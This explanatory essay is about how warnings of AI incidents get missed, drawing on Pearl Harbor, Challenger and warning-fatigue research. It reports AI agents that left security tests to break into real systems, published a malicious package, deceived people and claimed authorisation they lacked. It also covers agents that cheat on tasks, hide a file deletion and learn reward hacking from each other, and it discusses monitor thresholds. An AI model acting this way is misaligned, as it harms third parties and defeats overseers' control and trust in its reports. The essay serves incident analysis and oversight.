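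McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies and governments would share their own records. Eight years after starting work on it, he concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this has not happened as he hoped. Fear of lawsuits deters companies. Many instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but don't describe it as harm. Governments face political resistance when they collect data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

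McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, for which they already have ways of sharing information. This is probably the easiest place to start, and it would cover the intrusions of 2026. It might miss the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the fake web app that METR reported, because neither model broke into anything.

A collection that depends on public information also omits the earliest signs. Neither record could have included what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026, because OpenAI had not disclosed it. Uneven reporting would also affect a PRR calculated from such a collection, since companies differ in how much they publish and how closely journalists follow them.

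The OECD's record of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how little a public entry may contain at first. On 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its involvement, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* named neither a developer nor a model. Its AI-generated text attributed the breach to the system's "malfunction or misuse". This fairly reflected what Hugging Face had made public, but a malfunction would suggest that other developers should check their own agents, while misuse would suggest looking for a human attacker. Without the developer's name, an analyst also could not have grouped the entry with other incidents involving OpenAI's models.

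A second entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, covers intrusions into three organisations, so counting entries would give these three the same weight as the one at Hugging Face. In both cases agents had left a security test and broken into real systems, but a search by task would not have found the two entries together. The Hugging Face entry lists the AI system's task as "goal-driven organisation" and reasoning or planning, while the Anthropic entry lists it as "event/anomaly detection", which poorly describes what the agents were doing.

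### Testing the rules for raising an alarm

An analyst also needs a rule for deciding which incidents, or groups of incidents, deserve attention. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria and tried them on ten cases. For each case they asked whether the criteria would have raised an alarm, at what point and on what evidence. They then varied the facts to see when the answer would change.

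The criteria are a series of gates. The first is whether AI was a cause, and the second is whether the incident falls within the scheme's scope. At the third, a few kinds of event, such as help with a biological weapon or a developer losing control of a model, go straight to the highest level even if no harm has occurred. The fourth is a check for earlier incidents with the same root cause within a set period, and any found are assessed as a group. The remaining gates cover the type and severity of harm, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible and whether the event was a revealing near miss.

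Five of the ten cases reached the highest level, "escalate", which calls for international coordination. Two led to a lower-level alert, and the criteria ruled out three. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The false tip sent to the Philadelphia police would probably have failed at the first gate too, since the police had no way of knowing that an AI model had sent it.

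Grouping mattered most when each event was fairly minor. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, at the peak, of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale, while the whole pattern would rate 4 or 5. A system that assessed only single incidents would have missed the pattern. But the higher rating required judgement, because the case did not reach level 4 in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions.

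Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in existing rules that cause them to miss incidents:

- They often require proof of harm, even for events such as the theft of a model, where waiting for harm could be too late.
- They assess incidents individually, so many small harms never add up to a large one.
- Some thresholds are legal concepts that a company cannot measure in its data.
- They expect separate events, whereas some harms, such as chatbots worsening users' mental health, continue all the time.

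For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest an approach that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud and investigates when losses rise above a set level. An AI developer could likewise report an unusual rise in a type of harm. This requires agreed categories and enough past data to establish what is usual, but they acknowledge that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far.

These results are better evidence of possible weaknesses in the criteria than of how well they would perform. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on cases they chose themselves, and note that other assessors might have judged some of the cases differently.

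They also found that a trigger based on patterns needs data from several developers. For example, of the nine intrusions from Irregular's test environment, Anthropic had four, Google three, and Meta and OpenAI one each. If each company had a rule to raise an alarm after five incidents with the same cause, none would have raised one, but someone with all nine reports would have had enough after the fifth. The companies would still have had to notice the incidents first.

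Gomez and colleagues think developers could pool such data if they removed identifying details. Developers would have to choose those details carefully, since deleting the name of the test environment would have hidden what the nine incidents had in common. Pooling would not reveal every pattern. One of the ten cases was a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had identified these campaigns by other means, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete access to every developer's data would not have exposed the connection.

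## Why a true warning is hard to recognise beforehand

An analyst who has every relevant report may still miss a warning, because most early signs also have a harmless explanation. The best-known study of this problem is about the Japanese attack on the US naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, which killed more than 2,400 Americans.

### The signs before Pearl Harbor

American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941. But the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* explains that the Japanese army and navy used different codes, which the Americans had only partly broken. As Wohlstetter showed in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the government still had many signals of the attack, but each had another explanation that seemed at least as likely at the time.

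| When (1941) | Signal | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| January | The US ambassador in Tokyo passes on a Peruvian diplomat's report that Japan plans a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if relations break down | A rumour, which nobody in Japan could check |
| September | Tokyo asks its Honolulu consulate to report where in the harbour each ship lies | Japan collects information about ships in many ports |
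| November and December | The Japanese navy changes its radio call signs twice in a month | Preparation for an offensive in South-East Asia |
| Late November onwards | American listeners lose track of Japan's aircraft carriers | The carriers are in home waters, as during earlier silences |
| Early December | Tokyo orders several embassies and consulates to destroy their codes | A precaution in case war in Asia leads other countries to seize them |
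| 7 December, an hour before the attack | An American destroyer fires on a submarine near the harbour | Earlier reports of submarines had been false alarms |
| 7 December, under an hour before | Radar operators detect a large group of aircraft | American bombers are due from California |

Some of these explanations were partly true. American bombers were on their way, and Japan was preparing an offensive in South-East Asia. On 27 November the Navy Department had sent its commanders a "war warning", reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* from OLLI at George Mason University. The message predicted an aggressive move within days against the Philippines, Thailand or the Kra Peninsula, or possibly Borneo. Japan attacked the first three within hours of the raid on Hawaii. The warning was right about the timing and most of the places it named, but it did not mention Pearl Harbor.

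Wohlstetter argued that people attend to the signals that support what they already expect. The request for ships' positions in Honolulu would have stood out to someone who suspected a raid there, but anyone else would have seen it as one of many requests about ports.

Thomas Schelling went further in his foreword to the book, which SKMurphy excerpts. He thought the American government had been unusually alert but had expected the wrong attack. Planners, he wrote, tend to confuse "the unfamiliar with the improbable". A danger that nobody has seriously considered looks strange, so it seems unlikely, and so nobody studies it. He worried less about unskilled reading of signals than about "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely.

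However, two American commanders in Hawaii had written in March 1941 that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive there without any warning from intelligence. Their study apparently had little influence on how analysts read the signals in November. A congressional inquiry concluded in 1946 that, with more imagination, somebody should have identified Pearl Harbor as a likely target.

In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA with the same title as Wohlstetter's book, Northridge puts more of the blame on wishful thinking and a mistaken stereotype of Japan. If Northridge is right, clearer signals might not have helped much, because analysts who underestimated Japan could have explained them away too.

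### What pooling does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can show how much several weak signs are worth together. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the sign is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of danger to begin with, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that each sign has a likelihood ratio of 3. (These numbers are invented.)

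| Evidence | Odds | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One sign | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Two independent signs | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| Three independent signs | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| Four independent signs | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| Four reports of one event | 3 to 99 | 3% |

If four companies each see one warning sign, each will estimate the chance of danger at about 3% and may reasonably carry on as before. Someone who sees all four signs will estimate it at 45%. None of the companies has made a mistake, and none could have reached the higher figure from its own sign alone.

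The last row shows the opposite risk. A blog post, two news stories based on it and a database entry based on the stories may look like four signs, but they all describe one event. An analyst who multiplies the odds by 3 for each of the three later reports will turn a 3% chance into 45% without any new evidence. Repeated reports can make it more certain that the event happened, but they don't make the event stronger evidence of danger.

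Many real signs are only partly independent of each other. If each report after the first shares some causes with the others, and so has a ratio of only 1.5, four reports bring the chance to about 9%. How independent the signs are also depends on the question. The nine intrusions from Irregular's test environment all relied on the same fault, so they provide little more evidence than one intrusion would about how often testing companies misconfigure their networks. They provide somewhat more evidence about whether AI models will attack real targets, because they involved models from four developers.

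Pooling can also mislead if organisations send in only their suspicious findings. Suppose the sign appears in 30% of organisations if the danger is real and in 10% if it isn't. Ten organisations look for the sign and four find it. Those four positive results alone would put the chance that the danger is real at 45%. Each of the six negative results has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and together they reduce the chance to about 15%. Pooling only the positive results would therefore make the danger look three times as likely as it is.

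The starting figure matters just as much. The same four signs raise an analyst's estimate from 10% to 90%, but from 0.1% to only 7.5%. No amount of evidence can raise an estimate that starts at zero. The planners Schelling described, who had never seriously considered the danger, were roughly in this position.

### A model of when to warn

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell apply Bayes' rule to a threat that changes from day to day. Their model sets starting probabilities for the adversary's intentions, updates the estimate of the adversary's progress as signals arrive, projects when an attack might come, and compares the losses from an alert now with the expected losses from waiting.

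To avoid double counting, the model treats sources that depend on one another as a single source, with its own probability of being reliable. When a new report changes the analyst's view of a source, the analyst reassesses what that source reported earlier.

Blum and Paté-Cornell tried the model on the ten days before Pearl Harbor, using the radio silence of Japan's carriers as the continuing signal. US naval intelligence had taken the silence to mean the carriers were in their home ports. In the model, the probability of silence is 80% in home ports, but it is also 80% in the open Pacific, out of range of any target. The model also allows for the possibility that the American listening stations weren't working, in which case silence would mean nothing, however many days it lasted.

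Their early estimates, based on documents of the time, gave an 86% chance that the carriers' next target was Manila Bay in the Philippines and a 10% chance that it was Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is. As the silence continued, Oahu became more likely, because the carriers would probably have reached Manila by then. But even on 6 December, the model gave only a 2.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within a week.

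The model nevertheless recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December. Leaving timing aside, an alert is worth its cost c if

p × L > c

where p is the probability of an attack and L is the loss if it comes without warning. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that the loss at Oahu would be 100,000 times the cost of an alert, so a probability of one in 100,000 would have been enough. If an alert had cost a hundredth of the loss, the threshold would have been 1%. They acknowledge that their cost figures rest only on their own sense of history and that the date of the alert depends heavily on them. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that the navy should have raised an alert on 2 December. It is better evidence that looking only for the most likely target was a mistake.

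The calculation also doesn't test whether the starting probabilities are right. If every combination of target and urgency starts out equally likely, the estimated chance of an attack on Manila by 11 December falls from 71% to 16%. The model organises what people already expect, but it can produce alerts only for dangers that somebody has put into it.

### Whether such failures are inevitable

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argues that intelligence failures are inevitable. One reason is that the evidence is ambiguous, so careful analysts qualify their judgements and leaders can choose the interpretation they prefer. Another is that reforms weaken with time, because people stop taking a new procedure seriously after years without a surprise.

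Two crises illustrate his point that remedies create new difficulties. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, officials disregarded warning signs because the signs contradicted the finished intelligence assessments. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American decision makers made the opposite mistake and paid too much attention to the latest raw reports. A rule to trust raw reports would have helped in the first case but done harm in the second.

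The usual remedies have similar drawbacks. Appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view may help at first, but colleagues soon learn to discount a person whose job is to disagree. Giving every side an equal hearing strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and a leader who isn't an expert may be unable to tell them apart.

The 1973 war offers some support for Betts. Afterwards, Israel considered reforms including a stronger research department in its foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had a counterpart to each proposal, and its agencies had also failed to predict the war. But American analysts had relied heavily on Israel's assessment, so their failure was not an independent test of the American system.

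It is hard to test how often warning fails, because a successful warning can look like a mistake. Betts cites the argument that an attacker who has lost the element of surprise may call off the attack, which makes the prediction appear false. A forecaster can also be right almost every year and still be useless as a source of warning. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who said he "was only wrong twice" in dismissing predictions of war every year from 1903 to 1950.

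Even if some failures are inevitable, better methods may make them rarer. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers had made enough progress with a Japanese naval code to predict the attack on Midway, where the US Navy sank four Japanese carriers. Their evidence was much less ambiguous than before Pearl Harbor. A CIA review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, notes that he considers the inherent obstacles to good intelligence very resistant but "not immune to defeat". The Federation of American Scientists (2007) reports that the book recommends small changes over radical ones.

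Another reply is to rely less on certainty. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War to argue that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous gives policymakers a false sense of security. Officials who plan to act only on an unambiguous warning may never receive one. Wohlstetter similarly wrote in 1962 that plans must work without certainty.

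### Hindsight and the dots

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of the evidence. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), he gave students an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57%, on otherwise identical evidence. The outcome they were given also changed which details they found relevant. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but it still influenced their answers.

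Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were during the trips. Afterwards, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A manager who says after an accident "I always thought this would happen" may be sincere but wrong, so a forecast written down beforehand is much better evidence of what the manager expected.

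Wohlstetter noticed the effect in histories of Pearl Harbor. In a later paper that SKMurphy quotes, she compared hindsight to reading the last page of a detective story first. People forget the noise fastest, so the signals later seem far clearer than they were.

US agencies were criticised for failing to "connect the dots" before September 11. In his essay *Connecting the Dots* (2003), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell objected that the pattern becomes clear only once people know what happened. He reported that the FBI's counterterrorism division had 68,000 unassigned leads dating back to 1995. Four leads can be chosen from that many in almost a billion billion ways, and nearly all the combinations would mean nothing.

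The objection is strong against the claim that the full plot was visible, but weaker against more modest claims. A shared name or password can greatly narrow the search, so analysts don't have to test every combination. The FBI analyst who found the cable about Hazmi's flight in August 2001 was rereading records about known suspects, and OpenAI and Hugging Face found their link through identical stolen credentials. A sign can also justify a small next step, such as asking a colleague or delaying a test, without revealing the whole danger.

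Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by counting the false leads as well as the true ones. Reports written after a disaster rarely include this count, although estimating a likelihood ratio requires it. OpenAI has not published one for the alerts its on-call staff handled in June 2026.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

The break-ins that Anthropic found in its old transcripts are an example of a sign with two plausible explanations. On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. There was good evidence for this view. The models had open internet access despite being told they did not, and two of the three mostly wrote that the systems they found were simulated. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest model had stopped after recognising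 that its target was real.

In September Anthropic still blamed the open connection but concluded that the models had also been misaligned. The faults it identified were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. The company said its July claims about what its models believed had been too strong, because its only evidence was what they had written. Its revised judgement rested mainly on experiments with the three incidents it had known about in July.

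In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

This gap alone does not prove bias. The model in the run had been told that it had no internet access, whereas the copies saw none of the context. Someone with a strong reason to think a situation is simulated can sensibly discount one realistic detail after another. The details are also not independent evidence, since a single elaborate simulation would produce all of them.

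The model's behaviour in a second experiment is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload and added stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. If the belief in a simulation had been the main cause, weakening it should have made the attack less common. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

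Reruns also weakened the main reason for optimism in July. When Anthropic restarted the newest model from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know how long it would have continued. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions, but if its decisions were closely correlated, it might never have stopped.

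The third model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic asked whether the model had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that authorisation, the model always conceded that it had none.

Anthropic built simulated reenactments to find out whether the behaviour was more than a few unlucky runs. In one, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model could succeed only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic also reenacted a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately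 trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in a simulated environment, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use. Models that called the environment simulated were right, and in every run with severe harm, the model had described the situation as at least partly fake. The large difference between Mythos 5 and its successors is more informative than any single rate. The four original incidents are also a small sample, and they are related because all of them came from Irregular's test environments.

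Anthropic had seen a weaker sign before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward accepting that a task is impossible and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, so normal variation was a reasonable explanation. Staff also found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Its pre-release tests also could not have exposed the problem directly, because none included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

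Unlike the analysts of 1941, who could not rerun the Japanese fleet's movements, people investigating an AI incident can restart a model from the same moment, change one piece of evidence and measure how its behaviour changes. But they need access to the model and its transcripts, which usually means that they work for the developer or have its permission. The experiments also take time, and Anthropic published its revised judgement about six weeks after its first one.

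## How false alarms wear down attention

Anthropic could spend weeks rerunning a few incidents because it already knew they were serious, but staff who monitor agents may have only minutes to decide whether an alert matters. If dangerous behaviour is rare, most alerts turn out to be harmless, and people who have checked a hundred harmless ones may look less carefully at the next.

### The trade-off behind every alarm

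Signal detection theory explains why a warning system with imperfect evidence cannot avoid both false alarms and missed dangers. David Green and John Swets developed the theory in the 1960s, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. An alarm is a hit if there is a danger and a false alarm if there isn't, while silence is a miss if there is a danger and correct if there isn't.

Imagine a monitor that gives every transcript a suspicion score. Harmless runs score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, but scores in both groups vary (with a standard deviation of 1), so the groups overlap. The developer chooses the score at which the monitor raises an alarm:

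| Threshold | Dangerous runs caught | Harmless runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% |

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous runs but raises more false alarms. Only a better monitor can catch more dangerous runs and raise fewer false alarms. If a better monitor gave dangerous runs an average score of 3, a threshold of 2 would catch 84% of them and still flag only 2.3% of the harmless ones.

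The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake and on the base rate p, the share of all runs that are dangerous. An alarm is worth raising if

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one run in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should raise an alarm whenever the evidence is at least about a tenth as common in dangerous runs as in harmless ones. Even evidence that is several times more common in harmless runs should therefore raise an alarm.

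When dangers are rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Anthropic's first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If 100 of them were dangerous, a detector that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 99 true alarms and about 9,200 false ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person about nine months of full-time work.

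A stricter threshold might catch 80% of the dangerous transcripts and wrongly flag 0.01% of the others. That would leave only 1,000 alarms, 8% of them real, but the detector would miss 20 dangerous transcripts instead of one. Adding a second check as accurate as the original detector would work better, leaving 98 true alarms and about nine false ones. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check also wrongly flagged half of the false alarms, about 4,600 false alarms would remain and only 2% of all alarms would be real.

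The formula also assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, however many came before it. If false alarms make people respond less, they also cause misses. Suppose that staff properly investigate 30% of the alarms from the sensitive detector and 90% of those from the strict one. They would find about 30 of the 100 dangerous transcripts with the sensitive detector and 72 with the strict one. Roulston and Smith (2004) studied this problem for weather warnings in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* and concluded that forecasters should consider the public's intolerance of false alarms when choosing a threshold. Whether that advice applies to AI monitoring depends on how much false alarms reduce staff's response.

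### Whether people stop responding

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied warning fatigue, also called the cry-wolf effect, by telling volunteers that they would receive a painful electric shock at a set time, then cancelling it (*Cry Wolf*, 1984). He measured their fear by their heart rate and skin conductivity. People reacted less to a new threat after a cancelled one, especially if the cancelled threat had seemed likely or the new one resembled it. Explaining afterwards why the shock had not come did not restore the warning's credibility. But a calmer person may still take precautions, so these measurements are only indirect evidence of how people act on warnings.

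LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, measured decisions. They analysed the choices of 354 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night the student could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting paid off on average when the chance of frost was at least 20%. Most students also received advice from a computer, which recommended salt at a different threshold for each group:

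| Computer recommends salt when the chance of frost is at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Compliance (1.00 = advice made no difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 |

Students given the most cautious advice followed it less than students in the two middle groups followed theirs, and they made worse decisions. This is a cry-wolf effect, though a moderate one according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference. Compliance fell again at 40%, perhaps because the computer missed most of the frosts at that threshold. The experiment tested only a narrow range of false-alarm rates, so it can't show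 how people would treat a monitor whose alarms are 99% false.

Missed dangers damage trust in a different way. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) describes an online game in which people paid for protection against extreme seasons. According to Nautilus, participants whose forecasts often gave false alarms bought less protection than those given more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, with or without a warning, because they no longer trusted a forecast of safety.

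Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence concerns American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for factors such as the strength of the tornado, they found that areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher had 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They did not observe whether people took shelter, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

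In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found, across four surveys of about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States, that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting, with the odds about 1% higher for each extra percentage point in the ratio they perceived. But an earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues cite, found less protective action in counties with more false alarms. The newer surveys also had limited power to detect an effect, because about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false.

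The conflict may arise partly because respondents underestimated how many warnings were false. About 87% of warnings in their counties had been false, but their average guess was 39%, and their guesses were unrelated to the local rate. People can hardly lose trust over false alarms they haven't noticed. People who check alerts for a living do notice them, so experiments with operators are probably a better guide to AI companies than surveys of the public. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), David Getty and colleagues found that people at a computer responded more slowly when fewer of its warnings were genuine.

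Warning fatigue can also decline over time. Brenda Mackie studied Australians at risk from bushfires, and Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* reports that their fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined. The same false alarms can affect people differently. In Carnation, Washington, a siren falsely warned of a dam failure eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else came, but the director of the town's senior centre told Nautilus that the experience had left her organisation better prepared.

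The evidence therefore suggests that people become moderately less responsive to alarms when they see how often those alarms are wrong, but it does not show that every false alarm weakens the response to the next warning.

### The Israeli alert of spring 1973

The best-known example of warning fatigue in intelligence is the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. That April, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered an alert and a partial mobilisation. No attack came, and estimates of the cost range from about $10 million to $35 million.

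In the autumn, Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal again under cover of an exercise, and Zeira again thought war unlikely. This time Elazar did not seek a large mobilisation of reserves until the morning of 6 October, after a trusted source had warned that war would begin that day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, before most of the reservists could reach the front.

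According to the cry-wolf explanation, the spring alert made another one harder to justify. Zeira appeared to have been right, and Elazar had spent a lot of money preparing for an attack that never happened. Egypt had also repeatedly called up and released its reservists that year, so another call-up looked routine.

But the false alarm cannot have created Zeira's belief that war was unlikely, because he already held it in April. He assumed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, put much of the blame on this assumption. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph places more weight on Zeira's conduct in the last days before the war. Zeira let his superiors believe that special listening devices in Egypt were switched on when they were not, so the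 lack of alarming intercepts reassured Elazar.

Historians also disagree about whether the spring alarm was false. Some think Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, really planned to attack in May and then postponed the attack. Sadat later described the spring preparations as a deception. The alert probably gave Zeira's opinion more authority in October and made Elazar more reluctant to mobilise. It does less to explain why the intelligence assessment was wrong.

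### When the fault itself becomes normal

People can also ignore a danger when every alarm about it is correct. After the space shuttle's second flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket. The design did not allow for any erosion. Tests suggested that a seal would still work with considerably more damage, and the engineers judged the risk acceptable. When damage appeared on later flights, they studied it again and accepted that too. By January 1986 they had found damage in the boosters' main joints on seven of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA had examined. On the next flight a seal in one of these joints failed, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

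In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the engineers mostly followed NASA's rules and were not reckless. Each decision relied on the one before it, so what they counted as normal gradually changed. Anyone who first saw the whole record in 1986 would probably have been more alarmed than the people who learned of it one flight at a time.

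A run of safe flights was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. If damage to a joint had led to disaster 35% of the time, seven damaged flights would still have had about a 5% chance of all landing safely (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). On one flight a seal eroded by a third of its radius, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all and called the erosion "a clue that something was wrong."

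Warning fatigue makes people doubt that an alarm is true, whereas under normalisation of deviance they believe the alarm but no longer see the fault as a problem. Reducing false alarms may cure warning fatigue, but it would not have helped NASA, whose reports of seal damage were accurate.

The decision by OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June 2026 looks more like normalisation, because they knew the alert was correct. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what the staff had come to see as normal, and one decision isn't enough to show a gradual change.

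### Whether minor cheating hides serious misbehaviour

Cheating by AI agents is common enough to cause both problems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Two new Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all.

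*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the cases, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The other team could lose some work, but nobody would call it an emergency.

Rates in test scenarios don't translate directly into rates in ordinary use. But if a company ran a million tasks a day with a model that cheated in 0.8% of them, even a perfect monitor, with no false alarms, would report 8,000 cases of cheating a day, and nearly all of them would probably be minor.

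User reports have a similar mix. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. A reader who assumed that no report was severe would be right more than 95% of the time and would miss all 121 severe ones. (Nobody has verified the complaints, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the true share of severe cases could be lower.)

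Rarity alone makes people worse at finding things. In a 2005 study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. A reviewer looking for a dangerous transcript among thousands that show minor cheating has a similar task, although reading a transcript is different from scanning a picture.

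No published study appears to have measured whether frequent minor misbehaviour by AI systems makes AI companies' staff overlook serious misbehaviour. The luggage experiment makes this plausible. So do the cases in which staff at Anthropic and OpenAI set aside correct warnings, although those staff might have made the same mistakes without any earlier alarms.

There is also good reason not to treat minor cheating as noise. The attack on Hugging Face began with agents trying to cheat on a test, so the same aim can produce a trivial shortcut in one run and a break-in in another. InternetUA mentions an August study in which Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm even if they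 cheat no more often. A long record of harmless cheating by older models would then be poor evidence about newer ones, much as past flights were poor evidence about the shuttle's seals.

Agents may also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no shared record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record).

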